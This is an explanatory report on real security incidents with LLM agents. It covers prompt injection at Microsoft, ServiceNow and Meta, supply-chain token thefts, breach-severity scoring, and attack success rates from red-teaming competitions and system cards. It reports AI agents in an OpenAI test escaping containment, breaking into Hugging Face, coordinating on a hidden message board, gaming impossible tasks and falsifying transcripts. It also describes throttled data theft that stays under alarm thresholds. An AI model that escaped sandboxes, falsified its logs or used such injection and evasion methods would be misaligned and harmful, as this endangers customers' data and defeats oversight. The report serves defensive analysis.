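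No customer is known to have had data stolen. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft knew of no exploitation against customers, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists exploitation as "none" in an entry dated three days after the disclosure. Customers would have had trouble spotting a theft because it would have looked like a broken image. Microsoft runs the service, so it was better placed to detect one.

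Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. These scores rate how dangerous the flaw could be and are not evidence that anyone lost data.

EchoLeak was an early and unusually well-documented prompt injection attack that needed no click from the user. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection causing a concrete data leak in a production system. This is doubtful, because Willison lists 14 earlier reports of similar flaws in products such as ChatGPT and Slack, going back to April 2023.

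A related flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the agent sent the stolen data from the service's own servers. A company that monitored only its employees' computers might not have seen the data leave. Researchers reported ShadowLeak in June 2025, and the fix followed in early August. This attack, too, was a demonstration, with no public evidence of victims.

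### The ticket that recruited other agents

The closest real test to the invented company's case took place in 2025 on Now Assist, the AI system of the business software company ServiceNow. Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, created a user account that could write support tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. He planted instructions in one of that account's tickets and waited for an administrator to ask an agent to categorise the ticket.

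The categorising agent read the ticket and called a second agent that could read and update records. The second agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into Costello's own ticket, where his user could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello's instructions made agents send data out by email and give an ordinary user administrator privileges.

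By default, a Now Assist agent has the access rights of the person who started the task. Here that was the administrator, so the agents had an administrator's access while they followed a low-level user's instructions. This is another example of the confused deputy problem. The attack would have failed if the agents had been limited to the rights of the person who wrote the ticket.

Checking each agent separately could easily have missed the danger. The categorising agent read untrusted text but had no tool for editing records, and the agent with that tool had an ordinary job. They became dangerous together because ServiceNow's default settings grouped agents in the same channel into one team and let them find each other. The leak was also easy to overlook, since copying text from one ticket to another doesn't look like sending data anywhere. A company has to apply the three conditions to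 everything its agents can reach together, and count any place the attacker can read as a way for data to get out.

ServiceNow told Costello that the system was working as intended. In The Hacker News (2025), Costello calls the discovery alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI". The company updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk, but AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* (early 2026) reports that the feature was still on by default. Costello thinks customers should have to switch it on themselves, which seems right because many administrators don't know they have it.

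Costello told AdExchanger that only a human check could fix the problem. In his article, he also recommends splitting agents into narrow teams, which would greatly reduce the damage from attacks, though it would not stop them all. AppOmni has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a product that monitors agents for this kind of behaviour, but customers can adopt both measures by changing their settings, without buying the product.

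Human checks work only if people read what they approve. At the same event as Webb, Anthropic's Ashley Zlatinov warned that an agent asking for approval every 15 or 20 seconds would produce "consent fatigue". The support company could let its agent sort tickets without approval and require it only for outgoing email and changes to customer records.

### Demonstrations and real losses in 2026

In April 2026, Capsule Security showed that attackers could use public web forms to extract company data from agents on Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce. Both companies issued patches. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) classes this as an event that caused direct harm, although a security firm's research revealed the flaws. Anyone using a database of such incidents to count thefts would need to check whether each entry describes an actual theft.

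The July browser flaw that exposed Gmail and calendars to fake clicks was also a demonstration. According to Constantin, Manifold Security rated the flaw high severity by default and critical for users who had turned on "Act without asking", because the agent would then read their data silently.

Hackers used Meta's AI support assistant to break into thousands of Instagram accounts. Meta had launched the assistant in March to help people with account problems. The hackers told it they needed to recover an account and gave their own email address, and it sent the password reset link there. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, reports that the thefts began around 17 April and continued into June. Meta notified at least 20,225 people. The hackers could read private messages, contact details and dates of birth, though Meta said it didn't know what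 they had looked at.

The hackers could talk to the assistant directly, so they didn't have to plant instructions for it to find later. Meta said the tool "worked properly" and blamed separate code that should have checked whether the email address belonged to the account. That may well be accurate, and a better model might have made no difference, but the assistant gave the public a way to reach the faulty code. Meta removed the code and also switched off the assistant. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, mentions another failure at Meta, reported in March, in which an in-house agent exposed sensitive user data to people who weren't authorised to see it.

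In October, an agent took real customer records from WorkOS, a company that makes software for developers, apparently without anyone intending it to. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) reports that a researcher was testing an AI hacking tool called ARTEX. The researcher later came forward and said the agent had left its isolated test environment and reached WorkOS.

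The agent first accessed an internal sales tool on 25 October and retrieved records in bulk on 30 October. WorkOS noticed the unusual number of queries that day and removed public access to the tool. But the customers' records had already left the company, so the lack of malice is more relevant to what may happen to the data next than to whether a breach took place.

### Sears and the open databases

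Some leaks involve AI but no misuse of it. In 2026 the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found that anyone on the internet could open three databases belonging to Sears Home Services, an American repair company. The databases held about 3.7 million records of customer conversations, many with a chatbot named Samantha. Fowler describes the contents in *Lessons From A Chatbot Incident* as chat transcripts, audio recordings and phone call transcripts, with names, home addresses, email addresses and phone numbers.

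The total is a count of files rather than people, and SC Media breaks it down into more than 2.1 million text files, nearly 1.4 million audio recordings and over 200,000 spreadsheets and related files. One spreadsheet contained 54,359 complete chats, according to Fowler's original report for ExpressVPN. He notified the parent company, Transformco, and the databases were closed to the public the next day.

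The databases were open because they lacked an access restriction, which companies have known how to apply for decades. Nobody tricked the chatbot, and a model that resisted every planted instruction would still have left the data exposed. The chatbot matters mainly because automated support makes it cheap to record and keep every word a customer says. The invented company could reduce this risk by deleting old transcripts, but that would do little to stop someone from using planted instructions in a support ticket to reach live customer records.

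### What counts as a personal data breach

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach broadly, as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure of it or access to it. Hanganu (2018), writing for the compliance firm Advisera, adds that the definition covers actual breaches but not suspected ones.

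An agent that deletes a customer database can therefore cause a personal data breach even if nobody outside the company sees the records. PocketOS's lost bookings would be a plausible example if EU law applied, because they presumably included renters' names and the agent used a credential it should not have had. Routine deletion of old records would not count because it involves no breach of security.

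A misused agent can also cause a breach by altering personal data. In the breach notified in Spain, the agent changed personal data as well as viewing invoices. If a planted note made the support company's agent overwrite customers' addresses, that could be a breach even before anyone noticed a wrong delivery.

The definition also distinguishes a security flaw from an actual breach. EchoLeak was a dangerous flaw with no known breach. The Instagram thefts would count as breaches because strangers took control of people's accounts, even though Meta couldn't say which messages the strangers had read. An employee who uses the support agent to find a former partner's address would probably cause a breach too, even though the address never leaves the company's systems.

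### Scoring the harm to people

A breach can be anything from a nuisance to a disaster for the people concerned. ENISA's *Recommendations for a methodology of the assessment of severity* (2013), which the EU's cyber security agency wrote with the Greek and German data protection authorities, offers a formula for telling them apart:

severity = data type × ease of identification + circumstances.

| Part | Scale |
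|---|---|
| Data type | 1 for simple data such as contact details, 2 for behaviour such as location or habits, 3 for financial data, 4 for sensitive data such as health |
| Ease of identification | 0.25 (negligible), 0.5 (limited), 0.75 (significant) or 1 (maximum) |
| Circumstances | Up to 0.5 each for loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, plus 0.5 for malicious intent |

A score below 2 is low, 2 to just under 3 is medium, 3 to just under 4 is high, and 4 or more is very high. The maximum score is 6.

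The assessor can raise or lower the score for a type of data to fit the context. In ENISA's example, a list of names and phone numbers scores 1 if it comes from a supermarket, 2 if it comes from a seller of luxury cars, 3 if it comes from a pharmacy for people with diabetes, and 4 if the people on it work undercover for the police.

The score for data type is multiplied by the score for ease of identification because even very private information does less harm if nobody can tell whom it concerns. For example, medical results under a code number that outsiders can't link to a patient score 4 × 0.25 = 1. Points for the circumstances of the breach are then added, so they can only raise the total.

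Suppose the support company's customer records include invoices, which ENISA treats as financial data, so the data type is 3. The records also give full names and email addresses, which makes identification as easy as possible and scores 1. The attacker acted maliciously, which adds 0.5. The data went to a stranger who may sell it to any number of people, which adds another 0.5. The result is

3 × 1 + 1 = 4,

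or very high. Small changes to the case can produce a different result.

| What happens to the records | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal steals them, including invoices | 3 × 1 + 1 = 4 | Very high |
| A criminal steals only names and contact details | 1 × 1 + 1 = 2 | Medium |
| A criminal has the agent delete them, and nobody can recover the data | 3 × 1 + 1 = 4 | Very high |
| The agent deletes them by mistake, and the company easily restores a copy | 3 × 1 + 0 = 3 | High |

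The last score is hard to defend because ENISA describes "high" as serious difficulties such as stolen funds or a lost job, and these customers might never notice that anything had happened. The score is high because the formula counts the data type in full, however little the data was harmed. ENISA lets a company argue for a different level, and this company should argue for a lower one.

The theft's "very high" score also seems excessive for a few invoices for household goods, since it means consequences that people may never overcome, such as substantial debt. If the assessor thought the invoices revealed little about a customer's finances and lowered the data type to 2, the overall score would fall to 3. Patrick Van Eecke, of the law firm DLA Piper, argues that the formula makes assessments objective rather than dependent on gut feeling. It does make people state their assumptions, but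 they still have to judge whether the data type is a 2 or a 3.

An adaptation of ENISA's formula on the website of the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, adds all three parts together. On ENISA's scales, the coded medical results would score 4.25 instead of 1 before adding the circumstances of the breach, so hiding people's identities would hardly lower the score. The theft from the support company would score 5 instead of 4. A company should therefore say which formula it used, and shouldn't apply ENISA's levels to a score from the adapted formula.

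The number of people affected doesn't change the score in ENISA's method, although an assessor adds a flag when it exceeds 100. The theft of one customer's record therefore scores 4, the same as the theft of all 20,000. The Sears exposure might score 1 × 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, or low, if an assessor treated the conversations as simple data. Scoring this way makes sense for judging what one person may suffer, but the company also needs a measure that increases with the number of people.

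### The bill for 20,000 records

Suppose the support company spends $10 on each affected customer, to notify them, answer their questions and help them watch for fraud. If the attacker takes every record, the cost is

20,000 records × $10 = $200,000.

This is more than ten times either the $14,400 in idle wages or the $15,000 for the interrupted service. The $10 is an assumption that excludes fines, lawsuits and lost customers, and it doesn't measure the harm to the customers themselves. If the company's own staff answer the questions, the company must not count their hours again as rework.

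Narrower access would reduce this cost more than almost anything the company could do after the theft. If the database had released only the ticket's record, the same calculation would give $10. The company would still pay for an investigation, which might cost nearly as much for one record as for thousands.

A log showing that the agent had opened only 2,000 records would also reduce the bill, to $20,000.

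## When does one compromised agent become a wider security incident?

An attacker who controls the support agent may find something more useful than customer records, such as a key that also gives access to the billing system. The incident spreads when another system accepts the agent's credentials, code or messages without checking them again.

### How harm leaves the first agent

A compromise spreads most directly through the agent's credentials. The invented company's agent holds keys to the ticket system, the customer database and an email account. An attacker who copies them can keep using them after the company has switched the agent off. Some of those systems hold further keys. If the ticket system stores keys to five outside services, such as a payment processor and a delivery firm, an attack that began with one agent leaves the company with nine systems to check, including the agent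 itself.

A coding agent can also spread harm through the software it helps publish. Many developers' computers install new versions of a package automatically, so an altered package can reach people who have never used the agent.

A compromised agent can also spread harm to other agents. In the support-ticket scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an attacker moves from tickets to billing and refunds through the support agent. The attacker's requests need not look unusual, because the billing agent routinely receives requests from the support agent.

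The last route is through other companies' services. People give AI services standing access to their email, files or sales records so that an agent can work without asking for a password each time. A thief who breaks into one of these services may be able to use that access to reach many customers' data at once.

### A bug report and 4,000 downloads

Cline makes a coding agent that developers can install from npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. On 21 December 2025, it began using a second agent, based on Claude, to sort bug reports on its GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) admits that this setup was much the same as giving every GitHub user a command line.

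The agent had narrow permissions and couldn't change Cline's code. But it shared temporary storage with the program that published Cline's nightly releases, and someone who tampered with that storage could access the publishing keys. A reviewer who looked only at the agent's permissions would have missed this risk.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026. Cline did nothing until he made it public on 9 February, then removed the agent within half an hour and began replacing its keys. It deleted the wrong key for npm, but thought it had finished because a management page showed no active keys.

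On 17 February someone used the surviving key to publish a new version of the Cline package, and that version stayed available for about eight hours. The security firm StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. The number of people affected may be lower, since automated systems also download packages, sometimes repeatedly.

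The intruder's only real change was to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on the developer's computer. Cline says that nobody received malicious code and nobody's data was accessed. But the same key would also have let the intruder publish a program that stole passwords.

In October, someone published such a program in a different npm package. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) describes malware that collects credentials and can republish compromised packages, so one infected developer may infect others. Cross (2026) reports in *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* that the malware also looked for the settings of Anthropic's Claude.

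### One employee's "Allow All"

In June 2025 Context.ai released a consumer product whose agents could make presentations and spreadsheets and also act in a user's other applications. At least one employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and apps for other companies, signed up with a work account and gave the product "Allow All" permissions.

Password-stealing malware got into Context.ai around February 2026, according to Trend Micro. In March, Context.ai found an intruder in its cloud account. Its *Security Update* (2026) says the company stopped the intrusion, hired the security firm CrowdStrike, told one affected customer and shut the product down. At the time, the company didn't know that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens, which let one service act inside another without a password.

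The intruder used one of these tokens to take over the Vercel employee's Google account, and from there got into Vercel's own systems, where they read settings that customers had stored for their websites. Such settings often include database passwords and keys for other services, so a customer could lose control of a database because of an AI product it had never heard of.

Vercel (2026) hasn't said how many customers this affected. It first described "a limited subset", and later found a small number of additional accounts. The intruder could read only settings that customers had not marked as sensitive. Vercel checked its npm packages with help from GitHub, Microsoft and others, and found no tampering. It warned that all of the hundreds of people using Context.ai's product, at many organisations, might be at risk.

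The thief stole access that people had granted so that AI agents could work for them, and did all of this without having to trick an agent.

A much bigger theft of the same kind in 2025 involved Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. The Google Threat Intelligence Group found that, from about 8 to 18 August, a thief used Drift's tokens to export data from its customers' accounts at Salesforce, where many companies keep sales and support records. The thief then searched the records for more passwords and keys. Google later knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

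Cloudflare, one of the victims, found 104 of its API tokens in the stolen data and replaced them. SecureWorld's *Salesloft Drift Breach Exposes Salesforce Data at Top Cyber Companies* adds that Drift's owner, Salesloft, took the whole service offline for a security review, so the chat agents stopped working on customers' websites. The credential theft thus led to a privacy breach at some companies and a service disruption at others.

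*Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) reports a similar theft in June 2026 through Klue, a market intelligence service. The customers whose sales data was exposed included two security companies, Huntress and Tanium.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) found that the agents were its own, running in an internal test of their hacking ability with some of their usual safeguards switched off. No outside attacker directed them. The agents were supposed to attack practice targets inside an isolated environment, but they escaped and searched for material about the test.

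This was what the US agencies would call a control incident, not misuse or misappropriation, because nobody told the agents to do it. It is still useful evidence of how far harm can spread, because someone who took over a similar group of agents could do as much damage or more.

| | What the investigations found |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face's systems | Agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets, and gained administrator-level access to a group of servers |
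| Private material | They downloaded four private code repositories and obtained several credentials |
| Customers' content | They accessed five datasets, all apparently related to the test |
| Customers' records | They read only operational data about searches |
| Public models, datasets and packages | No sign of tampering |
| Other companies | They used four accounts on four other services, two of them only to read |

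The figures for servers and repositories come from OpenAI's later technical report. Those for customers come from Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the reconstruction's summary. The known harm to customers was small for such a deep intrusion, mainly because the agents, unlike a thief with the same access, weren't targeting customers.

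METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, were communicating on an improvised message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were impossible because of a mistake, and they started looking for ways to cheat.

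One agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users, which were already exposed on the internet, and posted them on the board, where the other agents could get them. Even if OpenAI had stopped that agent a minute later, the others could still have used the credentials.

Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to steal the test answers, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. METR's explanation is probably better, since it read the agents' reasoning and Hugging Face had to infer their aim from their actions. But METR's inquiry covered only part of the incident, and OpenAI could remove confidential details. METR says that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions.

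### Why nobody notices

OpenAI had warnings before the break-in. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious network activity, and staff traced it to agents in the same hacking test. They advised that there was no need to stop the run, presumably because the agents were supposed to be hacking.

On 4 July the agents overloaded an internal software library and it went down. The outage led OpenAI to discover that agents had gained administrator access to the library. OpenAI took the library offline, blocked the routes out that it knew about, and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents found another way out the next day.

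Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of an AI model that sorts its security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that it did not know which model was behind the agents. OpenAI didn't know either. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) notes that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether OpenAI was affected. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that its own agents were responsible.

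OpenAI owned the agents and had records of what they did. An ordinary company has less information, particularly if the attacker uses a valid identity. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that detection tools may then miss the intrusion until something clearly abnormal happens. At WorkOS, detection came only after a burst of queries.

A patient thief can avoid such a burst. The support agent opens about 400 customer records a day, one for each ticket. Suppose an alarm goes off if it opens more than 800. Taking all 20,000 records in one night would set off the alarm, but a thief could take an extra 400 a day without setting it off and have them all in 50 days. In the log, the theft would look like the agent's normal work of reading customer records.

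Lowering the limit would catch a faster thief but also produce false alarms on busy days. An alarm based on the rule of one customer per ticket would work better, because the first wrong lookup would trigger it, even if it was the only one that day.

Checks like this work only if the records are accurate. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, making it look as though they had run a different command. The falsifications were small, but an investigator who finds one has reason to doubt the other records. The support company should therefore rely on the database's own log of what it released, which the agent can't edit.

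### Who was responsible?

Suppose a poisoned ticket leads the support agent to tell a billing agent that a manager has approved a refund. The billing agent then tells a payment agent to send the money. The payment log names the billing agent, and the billing log names the support agent. An investigator can trace the payment back to the ticket only if every agent recorded which message it was acting on and the company kept all three logs long enough to compare them.

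Responsibility is harder to trace in larger groups of agents. In the OpenAI test, one agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active. Other agents split up their assignments and passed them on. Nine of the 30 agents METR picked at random had received work that originated with the coordinator. But the coordinator can't be blamed for the whole attack, because many of the other agents were already working on similar projects.

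Everyone agrees that the agents were OpenAI's. Schneier asks why nobody is charging the company under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compares the case to the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that spread across the early internet and whose author was convicted under that act. But Robert Morris released his program deliberately, while OpenAI was trying to contain its agents, so a prosecutor would probably find intent much harder to prove, however careless the containment was.

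Vercel and Context.ai emphasise different mistakes in the Vercel case. Vercel's account starts with the break-in at Context.ai. Context.ai points out that Vercel wasn't its customer, that a Vercel employee granted the permissions, and that Vercel's settings apparently allowed this. Both accounts can be true. Vercel could have prevented its own breach by blocking the grant, but only Context.ai could have warned its other users, and in March it hadn't yet realised that their tokens had been taken.

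Sometimes the person responsible is identified only because they come forward, as the researcher behind the WorkOS breach did. The agent's software would have been a poor clue to the researcher's identity because, according to Bot Mutiny, hackers had used the same tool, ARTEX, against South Korean banks.

### Cleaning up

The company usually has to cancel the agent's credentials first, because someone may still be using them. It should then test each old key to confirm it no longer works. Cline now requires this kind of check. Vercel also warned customers that deleting a project or account might not protect them, because the passwords stored there could still open other systems.

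The October worm is an exception to the usual order. Cross reports that it monitors the GitHub tokens it has stolen and deletes the user's home folder if anyone revokes them. A responder therefore has to remove that part of the worm first, which gives the thief a little more time with the tokens. Losing a developer's files may or may not be worse than that delay, so it helps to identify the malware before acting.

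Next, the company has to find every system the attacker reached. Cline reviewed everything it had released in the 58 days between introducing its bug-sorting agent and the release of the rogue package, and compared its npm packages with the original code file by file. Vercel also found customer accounts that someone seemed to have broken into separately. It closed the incident on 16 October, 180 days after announcing it.

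AI can speed up this search. Hugging Face used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which it says would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, which refused to help because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own computers, and advises others to have such a model ready in advance. METR used about $400,000 of free model credits in its inquiry and cautions that the AI agents it used for analysis were often unreliable.

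The support company must also clean the agent's memory and add-ons before turning it back on, because the old notes could carry the attacker's instructions into a fresh copy. It is safest to restore a version from before the first suspicious ticket and add later notes only after someone has read them.

Finally, the affected organization should notify partners whose systems the agent could reach, even if the law doesn't require it, because a partner can't cancel a stolen token it doesn't know about. Vercel published the identifier of Context.ai's app so that administrators elsewhere could search for it, which was more useful than a general warning.

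For the invented company, suppose all of this costs $80,000.

| Work | Assumed cost |
|---|---|
| Outside investigators, 60 hours at $500 | $30,000 |
| Checking nine systems at $2,000 each | $18,000 |
| Rebuilding and testing the agent | $16,000 |
| Cleaning its memory and add-ons | $8,000 |
| Replacing credentials | $6,000 |
| Telling partners and answering their questions | $2,000 |
| **Total** | **$80,000** |

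This leaves out the $200,000 for helping customers and the time support staff spend correcting old tickets, which the company counts elsewhere.

Limiting the agent's access would save less here than it did with the customer records, because the company would still have to investigate and rebuild. If the agent's keys worked on only one other system, the company would have two systems to check instead of nine, and the total would fall to $66,000. Bad logs could cancel out that saving. If the investigators needed twice as long because nobody had recorded what the agent read, the original bill would rise to $110,000.

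## How often do attacks succeed, and which harms are reported most?

A poisoned ticket does the support company almost no harm if its agent ignores the instructions. Researchers measure this with the attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wants. Published rates range from zero to more than 80%, depending on the model, the task, the safeguards and the attackers' effort.

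Public incident reports give some idea of how many people are attacking real agents, which a success rate can't show. But many of the reported incidents had no attacker.

### A competition to fool 13 models

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, held a three-week public competition to see how easily planted text could take over an agent. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Of these attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

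In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the participant controls part of a marketing email in the inbox. The participant tries to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, so that the user misses the deadline.

In most scenarios the agent also had to hide what it had done. Software checked whether it had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether its final answer gave the user any clue. The organisers tested concealment because users tend to see only the final answer, and the full record of an agent's actions is often too long to check.

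The concealment test lowered the success rates considerably. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, at 8.5%. It took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the concealment test in about 53% of those. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 0.5%. It met the test in only about 24% of the cases where it took the action, which implies that it took the action in roughly 2% of attempts. Some attackers, such as someone who wants to delete a database, may well not mind being noticed. They would succeed about twice as often as the reported rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about four times as often against Opus 4.5.

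Participants who kept trying eventually beat every model. They succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, based on the same data, reports that more capable models were not always harder to fool. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. A company therefore can't assume that the model that is best at the job is also secure.

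Success rates also varied by type of agent. Attacks succeeded 4.82% of the time against agents that called tools such as email or shopping systems, 3.13% against agents that operated a computer through its screen, and 2.51% against coding agents. The support agent is in the first group. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that coding agents did better because their test scenarios came from real coding sessions, which may have looked more like the models' safety training.

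The participants had advantages that a real attacker would usually lack. They could read the conversation up to that point, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Someone writing to the support company would have to guess what tools its agent has. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks.

That seems too reassuring about skilled attackers, because the rates are averages over all participants, and a few of them had a large influence on the results. One participant wrote a whole family of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. For a company with a determined enemy, that enemy's success rate matters more than the average.

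The percentage also depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. They submitted 67,634 attacks, of which 12.8% succeeded. Both 3.2% and 12.8% are correct, so anyone comparing two tests needs to know what each one counted as an attempt.

### Newer models and added safeguards

The competition tested models from 2025, and some later models resist attacks much better. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports tests using 1,130 attacks from a follow-up to the competition, chosen because they worked on several models. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For the previous version, Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5% and 5.5%.

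Anthropic also tested its models against attackers that refine their methods as they go. The coding and computer-use tests used Shade, an automated attack tool from Gray Swan. Professional testers supplied the attacks for the browser test. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The models used extended thinking in all of these runs, meaning they reasoned at length before acting.

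| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Computer use | 200 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Browser use | 10 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

The safeguards are separate programs around the model. One, which Anthropic calls a probe, inspects what a tool returns and flags text that looks like a planted instruction. In the browser test, a second program also blocked tool calls that seemed dangerous, and no attack got past both.

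These programs can matter more than the model. Claude Mythos 5 is more powerful than Opus 4.8, but without safeguards it did almost as badly in the browser test, with an attack success rate of 29.7%. With both safeguards, its rate also fell to zero. VentureBeat reports that the May system card for Opus 4.8 gave rates of 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them. By July, the rate with the stronger set of safeguards was 0.08%. The support company built its own agent, so it can't assume that it gets the same protection as customers who use Anthropic's products.

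Extended thinking had no consistent effect on how often attacks succeeded. It cut the success rate of attacks against Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser.

If an attack fails in every one of *n* independent trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. For 1,290 browser attempts, that limit is 0.23%. But the ten attempts on each scenario resemble each other, so it is safer to count the 129 scenarios, which gives a limit of 2.3%. This limit applies only to attacks like those in the test.

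TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to resist about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's rules, and 3.77% of indirect ones. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives OpenAI's results for its successor, which amount to failure rates of 0.01% for direct attacks and 2.87% for indirect ones. OpenAI seems to have nearly eliminated successful direct attacks in its tests, but indirect attacks are the greater danger to an agent that reads strangers' tickets.

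Anthropic's and OpenAI's test results are hard to compare. Anthropic tested three versions of GPT-5.6 against the Gray Swan attacks, and after 15 attempts the attacker had succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. OpenAI's tests reversed the order, with Luna the most robust at 2.94% and Sol the least. The companies used different attacks, so both sets of results could be correct. But a buyer who used only one set to choose the most robust version would pick the least robust version in the other.

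Anthropic also had a commercial interest in its comparison, although it ran its own models without added safeguards and tested its rivals' models through public services that may have had them.

Both companies have since released newer models. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card Anthropic published for those models in November. The card includes a section on prompt injection, so the Opus 5 results are no longer Anthropic's latest.

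**Asking the agent directly.** Someone with legitimate access can ask the agent for something harmful without using planted text. In a test reported in the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic gave Claude Code 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware, and ran each ten times. Opus 5 refused 89% of the time. In a separate test of 112 harmful tasks on a computer, it refused 93.75% of the time. It also completed 99.82% of a matching set of legitimate security requests, so it wasn't simply refusing everything.

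The model has an 11% chance of not refusing, which is about 20 times the rate at which planted text succeeded in the coding test. The two tests measure different things, and a model that doesn't refuse may still do the task badly. Progress on one problem doesn't guarantee progress on the other. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, planted instructions became about 13 times less likely to work in coding, while the refusal rate in Claude Code hardly changed.

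### Trying again

An attacker who fails with one ticket can send another. The calculation is the same as for someone who keeps asking a model that usually refuses. If each of *k* independent attempts has a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

For Opus 5, with *p* = 0.2% and *k* = 15, the formula gives 3.0%.

Anthropic measured 2.0%. Rounding can't fully explain the difference, because even if the true rate for one attempt were 0.15%, the formula would give 2.2%. The gap is much bigger in other tests. CAISI found in January 2025 that five attacks on an agent succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt each, and 80% with 25 attempts each. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) when the model operated a computer through its screen.

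| Test | One attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan attacks | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI's five attacks | 57% | 25 | Almost 100% | 80% |

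The formula's estimate is too high every time because attempts aren't independent. Some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, and an attack that fails once in a hard scenario will probably fail again. Opus 5's computer-use test is the clearest case. Shade made 2,800 attempts across 14 scenarios and succeeded about 15 times, all in the same scenario, where the success rate was around 7.5%.

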